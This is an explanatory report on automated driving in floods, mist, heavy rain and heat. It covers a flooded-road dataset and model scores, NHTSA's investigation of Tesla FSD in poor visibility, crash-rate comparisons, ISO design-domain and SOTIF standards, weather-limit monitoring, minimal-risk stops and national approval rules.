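Even a car that detects the water does not measure its depth, which matters because cars float. A 2.2-tonne car with an 8 m² underside floats once the water is about 28 cm above its floor, or roughly 43 cm above the road with normal ground clearance. Water leaking in delays this, but a current can push a car sideways before it floats. Where a road slopes down into a flood at 5%, the water is 43 cm deep less than 9 m from its edge, a distance a car covers in half a second at 64 km/h.

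A detailed map could help a driverless car estimate the depth of floodwater. Still water is level, so its surface is at the same height as the road at the water's edge. If the map shows that the lowest point of the road is 60 cm below this edge, the water there is 60 cm deep. On a 5% slope, misplacing the edge by 1 m changes the estimate by only 5 cm. The method fails if the flood has washed the road away, and AccuWeather warns that shallow-looking water can hide washed-out pavement, stalled cars or a strong current. The car could also use other vehicles to estimate depth, since water halfway up the wheel of a car ahead is about 35 cm deep at that spot.

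### A dataset of flooded roads

Researchers have had few recordings to test such ideas on. In *FRED*, Malone, Demmel and Glaser (2026) describe the first driving dataset they know of that focuses on water on the road and combines several kinds of sensor. They collected most of it around Brisbane, Australia, after major floods in 2025. At five sites, they drove a Renault Zoe as close to the water as was safe. The car carried front and rear cameras, a 64-beam lidar, and a motion sensor with satellite positioning accurate to a few centimetres.

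The dataset has about 5,340 samples. Labels divide the front camera's images of the flooded drives into water, road and everything else. Software carried each label forward from one video frame to the next, and people checked and corrected the results. Malone and colleagues did not label the lidar data directly, because much of the water returned no points. But they kept a record of every pulse that failed to return, so a model can learn from the gaps. They also recorded dry drives at four of the sites, which others can use to build maps.

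The team then tested five existing models that find water in images. The table shows the average overlap (IoU) between the water each model marked and the labeled water.

| Model | Cambogan | Dairy Creek | Holmview | Mount Cotton | Pullenvale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLab V3 with reflection attention | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.87 | 0.18 |
| V-Flood | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| YOLOv8 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
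| GA-Nav, trained on RUGD | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| GA-Nav, trained on RELLIS-3D | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

DeepLab had trained on the Mount Cotton recording, so its 0.87 there is not a fair test. It has an extra layer that directs its attention to reflections in an image. Mount Cotton has puddles, whereas three of the other sites have serious floods and Pullenvale has a stream running across the road. DeepLab evidently learned to recognise puddles but not floods. The other four models had trained on different material, such as off-road scenes or flood-monitoring video, so domain shift probably explains much of their trouble as well.

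Even the low scores may overstate how well some models detect water. When an image contains no water and a model marks none, Malone and colleagues count the overlap as 1. A model that never reported water would therefore average 0.25 at a site where a quarter of the images were dry. The choice is reasonable, since a car must also recognise a dry road, but the average alone can't show whether a model finds some of the water or none.

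The errors match what happened on the streets. The models had particular difficulty detecting water farther away. DeepLab marked one flood fairly well from close up but missed most of it from a moderate distance. A car with the same weakness would detect the water too late to stop. The models also marked water on dry roads with shadows or uneven surfaces, which could make a car brake unnecessarily.

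Floods can make it harder for a car to recognise where it is, which matters for the map method. Malone and colleagues tested eight programs that match a camera image to earlier images of the same place. All eight found a match within 10 m for every dry image, but this test was easy because the team recorded both sets of dry images on the same day. On flooded roads, the success rate fell by an average of 5 to 8 percentage points for seven programs and 18 for the eighth. At Cambogan, success rates ranged from 61% to 90%. A car with good satellite positioning would depend less on such matching.

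### Tesla and reduced visibility

The largest public inquiry into automated driving in poor visibility concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a camera-based Level 2 system that still needs a human driver. FSD includes what the regulator calls a degradation detection system, which is meant to recognise when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024, after crashes in which this system may have failed. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, usually the last stage before it closes a case or seeks a recall. The document opening that analysis (NHTSA, 2026) covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and lists nine incidents, in which one person died and one was injured. According to Just Auto, the regulator is also examining whether six more crashes fit the same pattern. In several of the crashes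 under review, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla has since updated the software, but by its own analysis, the update might have affected only three of the nine incidents if the cars had already had it.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks whether FSD alerts drivers early enough to respond. At 100 km/h, a driver who takes 2 seconds to react travels 56 m before braking. If mist cuts visibility to 50 m, a warning triggered by an obstacle comes too late, so the car has to warn the driver about the mist itself.

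The request, dated 2 July, gave Tesla until 12 August to answer. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), drawing on the news site Electrek, reports that the request also sought material related to an internal Tesla document about radar and to a 2024 change that turned the visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described the investigation as under way.

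The case provides limited evidence about fog because the published totals combine crashes in sun glare, fog and airborne dust. Nobody outside Tesla can calculate a crash rate, since that would require knowing how far FSD has driven in such conditions. Information about the nine incidents came from Tesla, mandatory company crash reports and the press, so other incidents may be missing.

### The Gulf, Singapore and southern China

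Operators in the hottest and wettest places have disclosed the least. Outsiders can't check WeRide's reported success in Abu Dhabi and Dubai without knowing how often cars were withdrawn or their computers slowed down. Companies also run robotaxis in Riyadh, which has similar heat, and in southern Chinese cities such as Guangzhou and Shenzhen, which have monsoon rain and typhoons. A record of the hours each fleet lost to weather would be more informative than launch announcements.

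Singapore publishes the distance its autonomous vehicles cover, but by the earlier estimate they drove through only a few hours of downpour in nine months. Even a perfect record would therefore be weak evidence that they can handle such rain.

At least a hundred Baidu robotaxis stopped abruptly in traffic in one Chinese city in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). No report blamed the weather, and the failure seems unrelated to it. But a cloudburst could also stop many cars in one district at once, when emergency vehicles most need the road.

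The best evidence on heat may come from Phoenix, where Waymo has carried passengers without a driver since 2020. If heat regularly disabled its cars, passengers and other drivers would probably have noticed, as they did with the floods. Slower processing on hot days would be much harder for them to notice, and Waymo does not publish its crash figures by temperature.

### Do automated cars crash more in bad weather?

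Waymo compared more than 220 million driverless miles (about 350 million km), up to the end of March 2026, with human driving in the same areas over the same period. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury and 94% fewer with serious or fatal injuries. The comparison does not account for differences in the weather in which each group drove, so Waymo goes too far when it describes the human drivers as being "in the same conditions".

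The figures count injury crashes and end just before the floods of April and May. Including those floods would hardly have changed them, because no one was reported hurt. The count leaves out incidents without injuries, such as a car stranding a passenger in water for an hour or floating into a creek with nobody inside.

In *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles. They concluded that automated vehicles were less likely to crash in most similar situations, but 5.25 times as likely to crash as human-driven ones at dawn or dusk. If that is right, it is a concern for monsoon regions, where the heaviest rain often falls towards evening.

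However, a study that starts from crashes does not measure how much each group drove in each condition. Suppose 4% of automated vehicles' crashes and 8% of human drivers' crashes happened in rain. Automated vehicles might be better in rain, or they might have done half as much of their driving in it. The second explanation is quite likely if the fleet parks in storms.

This selection effect barely distorts the overall comparison. If people do 1% of their driving in storms that would make Waymo pause, and their crash risk triples in those storms, their average risk is about 2% higher than it would be without them. Correcting for this would lower Waymo's 82% advantage in crash rate by less than half a percentage point.

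But this severely limits what the record can show about how the cars drive in storms. Waymo estimates that its cars had 707 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. With the 82% reduction, that implies about 860 expected human crashes, or 3.9 per million miles. If the fleet drove 0.1% of its distance, 220,000 miles, in severe storms before it could pause, human drivers at triple their normal risk would have had between two and three injury crashes over that distance. If Waymo's cars were only as safe as people in storms, they would still have about a 7% chance of having no such crash, and one or two would be unremarkable. A record that small can't show whether the cars are somewhat better or somewhat worse than human drivers in storms.

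The few storm miles a cautious fleet records are also unusual. Its cars drive in storms mainly when one arrives sooner than forecast, as in Atlanta, and they leave the road as soon as the company can recall them. The record would then consist largely of sudden floods, with little of the steady, heavy rain that a taxi in Kochi or Mumbai would have to drive through for hours.

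## How does a car know that the weather has exceeded its limits?

A car can check a weather limit only if the limit is a number it can measure. Cars can measure heat well, but rain and mist only roughly. Stopping can be the wrong response once a car has passed its limit. Approval rules mostly let the manufacturer set the limit.

### Writing the limit down

ISO 34503, the standard for describing an operational design domain, has separate clauses on air temperature, rainfall and airborne particles. ISO (2023) asks for objective boundaries and lets developers list conditions that they include, exclude or accept only with restrictions. An entry for an imaginary taxi on a hill road might look like this:

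| Condition | Limit | Restriction within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rainfall at the car, averaged over one minute | Up to 30 mm/h | At most 40 km/h above 10 mm/h |
| Visibility at the car | At least 50 m | At most 40 km/h below 100 m |
| Air temperature | 0 to 45 °C | None |
| Flooded road | Excluded | – |

According to the earlier braking table, a car travelling at 40 km/h on an 8% descent can stop within 25 m, half the lowest visibility in this entry. A draft of the standard, ISO (2022), has a similar example, with a top speed of 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain.

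The draft also suggests that a limit could allow "up to 2 minutes of heavy rainfall", but no car could check that without a figure for "heavy". *PAS 1883:2020* (Khastgir, 2020) offers optional rainfall classes, in which heavy rain ranges from 7.6 to 50 mm/h. A car built for "heavy rain" might therefore reach its real limit at either end of that range.

Even a figure in mm/h is incomplete without an averaging period. Five minutes of rain at 120 mm/h in an otherwise dry hour averages 10 mm/h over the hour. A car limited to 10 mm/h would be within its limit by the hourly average but far outside it by the one-minute average during the rain. Khastgir requires developers to state the period and the area, but a sample entry in the same document, for an off-road trial in a London park, allows rain "up to 10 mm/h" without stating either. The British standards body BSI has since replaced the document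 with a guide to ISO 34503, and according to its scope, BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain* includes detailed examples of how to describe rain over space and time.

ISO 34503 doesn't cover how a car should monitor its limits. ASAM, an association that develops standards for vehicle testing, says development engineers need "clear criteria how to detect at runtime" that a car is leaving its design domain.

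### Hazards without a fault

A car that hits a lorry in mist may have no broken parts. Another standard, ISO 21448, covers this kind of hazard. It deals with "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which ISO (2022) defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from weaknesses in the system's specification or performance. Faults such as a damaged camera fall under ISO 26262, as ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* explains.

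If a car is specified to slow down at floodwater when it should stop, it will drive into the flood even if it detects the water perfectly. This is a weakness in the specification. If a camera can't pick out a pedestrian in mist, the weakness is in performance, and the standard calls the mist a triggering condition. Heat can fall under either standard. A chip that burns out has a fault, but one that slows down to avoid overheating is working as designed, so the late detections it causes probably count as a SOTIF problem.

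ISO 21448 sets out a process rather than a pass mark. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), developers specify the system, search systematically for weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them, and keep monitoring the cars in use. The standard's remedies include restricting what the system may do and handing over control. A weather limit is one such restriction, and it works only if the car detects when it has reached the limit.

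### Measuring rain

The rain sensor behind many windscreens shines infrared light into the glass at an angle. Dry glass reflects the light back to a detector, while drops on the outside let some of it escape. The sensor measures how wet a small patch of glass is, which depends on the car's speed as well as the rain. Spray from a lorry can trigger the sensor even when it isn't raining.

Wiper speed is an even cruder signal, because once the wipers reach their top setting, they run at the same speed in 50 mm/h of rain as in 100 mm/h. But both signals help judge how much the water on the glass is impairing the camera's view.

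The lidar-based rainfall estimates mentioned earlier, which were off by 55%, are too inaccurate to tell 20 mm/h from 30.

It may be easier to monitor the lidar's own performance. On a road the company has mapped in dry weather, software can predict how many pulses should return from each stretch and compare this with how many do. Missing returns could mean either mist or a wet road, but mist also adds false points near the car, so the software should count both missing returns and false points. It should also count returns from dark surfaces, because lidar can still detect reflective signs in mist that hides a tyre.

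### Estimating visibility from camera images

As a car approaches a dark post in mist, the post stands out more from the mist behind it. Suppose that from 30 m away the post is 30 brightness levels darker than the mist, and from 20 m away it is 55 levels darker. The extinction coefficient is then ln(55/30)/10 = 0.061 per metre, which gives a visibility of 49 m.

*Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images* applies this idea to many objects at once. Two cameras side by side supply the distances, and the software finds the extinction coefficient and the brightness of the mist that best fit all the observations. It updates the estimate every 5 m, or about three times a second at 60 km/h.

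In simulated fog with visibilities of 30 to 80 m, the method's average error in estimating the extinction coefficient was 6%, 9% and 18% on three sets of images. In real fog near Edinburgh, it separated thin fog from thick better than the other methods tested, but no one had measured the true visibility, so its accuracy there is unknown.

The method has weaknesses that matter on a mountain road. It works only in daylight and does badly in countryside with few distinct features. In one simulated town with 30 m visibility, the software could no longer track the car's movement and produced no estimate. The method measures only the mist around the car, so it can't warn of a denser bank beyond the next bend.

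### Asking the model

Software can also check whether its perception is getting worse, for example by running several detectors on the same image and measuring how much their results differ. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) found that fog density and the height of the sun affected detection more than the other weather settings tested, and that the detectors' results differed more in critical conditions. This method could miss a failure if the image is so grey that every detector reports an empty road. A single network's confidence may be no more reliable, as the Swiss tests showed.

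A car can also use a model to name the weather. *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a model that combines images and language to choose between "clear", "heavy rain" and "dense fog". The model was right 57% of the time before additional training, and 99.8% after training on 8,448 images from the CARLA simulator. The test images came from the same simulator, so it would probably do worse on real roads. A label such as "heavy rain" also doesn't indicate whether rainfall has exceeded a limit of 30 mm/h.

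### Forecasts, roadside stations and heat

Forecasts work best for decisions about a whole fleet, such as Waymo's pauses before storms. They are too coarse for a single bend because, as Khastgir notes, rainfall can vary over tens of metres. Roadside instruments measure visibility well, but only where they stand. If stations are 5 km apart, a bank of mist 500 m long has only a one in ten chance of covering one. Stations are more useful where mist or flooding is common. ASAM also wants road operators to be able to warn vehicles before the vehicles choose a route that will probably exceed their limits.

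Heat is much easier to monitor. A car can measure the temperature of its chips and how long each image takes to process. A limit on processing time would probably protect passengers better than a limit on air temperature, since it would also detect slow processing caused by a blocked fan on a mild day. Software could compare the road's temperature with that of skin and treat a thermal camera as unreliable when the two are close.

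### How many false alarms are acceptable?

Suppose the hill taxi has to leave automated driving when visibility falls below 50 m. Its visibility estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of 15% of the true visibility, which is within the range of typical errors in the simulated tests. Of 1,000 readings in mist, 900 come from places where visibility is 60 m and 100 from places where it is 40 m. The table shows what happens when the alarm is set to go off at different estimates.

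| Alarm goes off below | Missed alarms (out of 100) | False alarms (out of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 20 | 43 |
| 50 m | 5 | 120 |
| 55 m | 0.6 | 260 |

Raising the alarm level from 50 to 55 m removes nearly nine tenths of the missed alarms but more than doubles the false ones. A false alarm that only slows the car delays it by a few seconds, while one that makes it stop in a lane could cause a crash. It therefore makes sense to set a cautious level for slowing down and to require stronger evidence before stopping.

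Averaging four readings would halve the spread if their errors were independent. At an alarm level of 50 m, this would cut false alarms from 120 to about 12 and nearly eliminate missed alarms. But in the simulated set with the largest errors, the total error was typically 21% while the estimates varied by only 10%. This suggests that much of the error persisted from one reading to the next, and averaging can't remove that part.

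### Slowing down and widening the gap

Slowing down is usually the best first response because it shortens the stopping distance and gives the sensors more time. The car can slow gradually as visibility falls, before it reaches its final limit.

Yang and colleagues also tested wider gaps between cars. Their software converts the model's weather labels into two numbers, one for tyre grip and one for how reliably the car can observe the road ahead. These numbers set how hard the car may brake and steer and how closely it may follow. On average, the car stayed 24 m behind the one in front on a clear day and 41 m behind in fog.

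When the car in front braked suddenly, the adaptive system completed all 54 runs safely, while the same controller with fixed settings completed 44. But nine of the ten extra successes were on snow. On a wet road at night in rain, the adaptive system completed all 18 runs safely and the fixed version completed 17, which is very little evidence that the adaptive system helps in a monsoon.

The system could also react late in patchy mist. It checks the weather every 2 seconds and needs another 1.2 seconds to process the image, so a car at 60 km/h could travel about 53 m into a bank of mist before adjusting. A wider gap also makes the car ahead harder to see in mist, so the software may have to rely on tail lights or radar.

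Rerouting avoids the weather altogether if another road exists and the warning comes early enough. Many hill towns have only one road in.

### Handing over to a person

A Level 3 car can ask the person in the driver's seat to take over. Under UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, that person normally has at least 10 seconds to respond before the car begins a stopping manoeuvre. At 60 km/h, the car travels 167 m in that time, which is more than three times as far as the driver can see when visibility is 50 m.

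Handing control to a person helps most when the problem is in the car. If water covers one camera or the computer has overheated, a person looking through a clean windscreen may still see the road well. In thick mist, the person can't see the road either, and has only just turned their attention from something else. The car should therefore ask the person to take over before it enters the mist, or slow down first and keep driving until the person is ready.

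A driverless taxi can contact remote staff instead. They reversed a Waymo out of floodwater in Atlanta, but in mist they would have to rely on the same camera images as the car.

### Is it safer to stop or to drive on?

If no one can take over, the car has to reach a minimal risk condition, which means a stable stop. In a foggy bend, stopping in the lane may be more dangerous than continuing slowly. Suppose a human driver approaches from behind at 60 km/h, sees the stopped car when it becomes visible at 50 m, reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s². The driver needs about 60 m to stop, so they hit the car at about 32 km/h.

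If the automated car instead continues at 20 km/h, the driver behind only has to slow to the same speed. The gap closes by about 32 m as the driver slows, so there is no collision. The automated car can stop within 7 m on a level road, so it could drive on to a lay-by if its sensors still work at that range. Hazard lights make both options safer because lamps remain visible from farther away. If the sensors have failed completely, the car has to stop where it is.

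Floods call for a different response. A car that detects water in time should stop before reaching it, then reverse or turn round if the road behind is clear. Once the car is in the water, stopping there can be the worst choice. If the water is 20 cm deep and rising by 1 cm a minute, a car that floats at 43 cm will start to float after 23 minutes. The definition of a minimal risk condition that Khastgir uses refers only to the risk of a crash, so a car could meet it while the water rose around its passengers.

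A company can prepare by marking safe stopping places on its maps, away from bends and low ground. The draft of ISO 34503 says monitoring should predict the limit "with sufficient time buffer". On a hill road, this means the car has to decide whether to continue before it passes the last lay-by. Keeping the fleet parked avoids the problem but leaves people without transport for much of a monsoon.

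### What do approval rules demand?

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the UN's new framework as a safety-case approach, in which the manufacturer must show that its system poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must also support its stated weather limits with evidence. The rules appear to set no rainfall, visibility or temperature at which every car must be tested.

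The framework consists of UN Regulation 185 and a companion Global Technical Regulation. Regulation 185 can't take effect before the end of January 2027 because governments still have time to object. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes the Global Technical Regulation, which calls for virtual, track and road tests and for monitoring after cars go on sale. China and the United States helped lead the work on it, according to Internet Info Agency's *UN Adopts First Global Technical Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The Global Technical Regulation binds manufacturers only where a country writes it into its own law.

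National rules differ more in who checks the limit than in what the limit should be:

- **United States:** Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator mostly acts afterwards, as it did with Waymo's flood recall. California's 2018 rules for driverless permits required companies to identify common conditions, such as fog and wet roads, in which their cars could not drive reliably.
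- **China:** Guidance from the industry ministry in 2021 requires an automated car to recognise when it no longer meets its design conditions, and to reduce the risk until it reaches a minimal risk state.
- **Singapore:** Every car must pass safety assessments, but the published steps include no rain test.
- **United Arab Emirates:** Dubai's 2023 law makes the emirate's transport authority responsible for licensing autonomous vehicles. It appears to contain no heat test.
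- **India:** There still appears to be no general approval route for driverless cars. A 2019 change to the Motor Vehicles Act lets the government exempt vehicles for research and testing.

None of these rules appears to require a test in the most extreme local weather, such as a cloudburst in Mumbai or a 50 °C afternoon in the Gulf. Under an older rule, UN Regulation 152, the approval tests for emergency braking in cars take place on a dry road in air between 0 and 45 °C.

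A manufacturer can therefore avoid proving that its car works in a cloudburst by excluding cloudbursts from the design domain. But the car will still encounter them, so regulators could test how it responds. The draft of ISO 34503 recommends testing inside, across and beyond the limits, including checking whether the system refuses to switch on. An authority in Mumbai could drive a car with a 30 mm/h limit into artificial rain of 100 mm/h and measure how long it takes to react and where it stops. An authority in Dubai could put a car with a 45 °C limit in a chamber at 50 °C and check that it refuses to start a trip.
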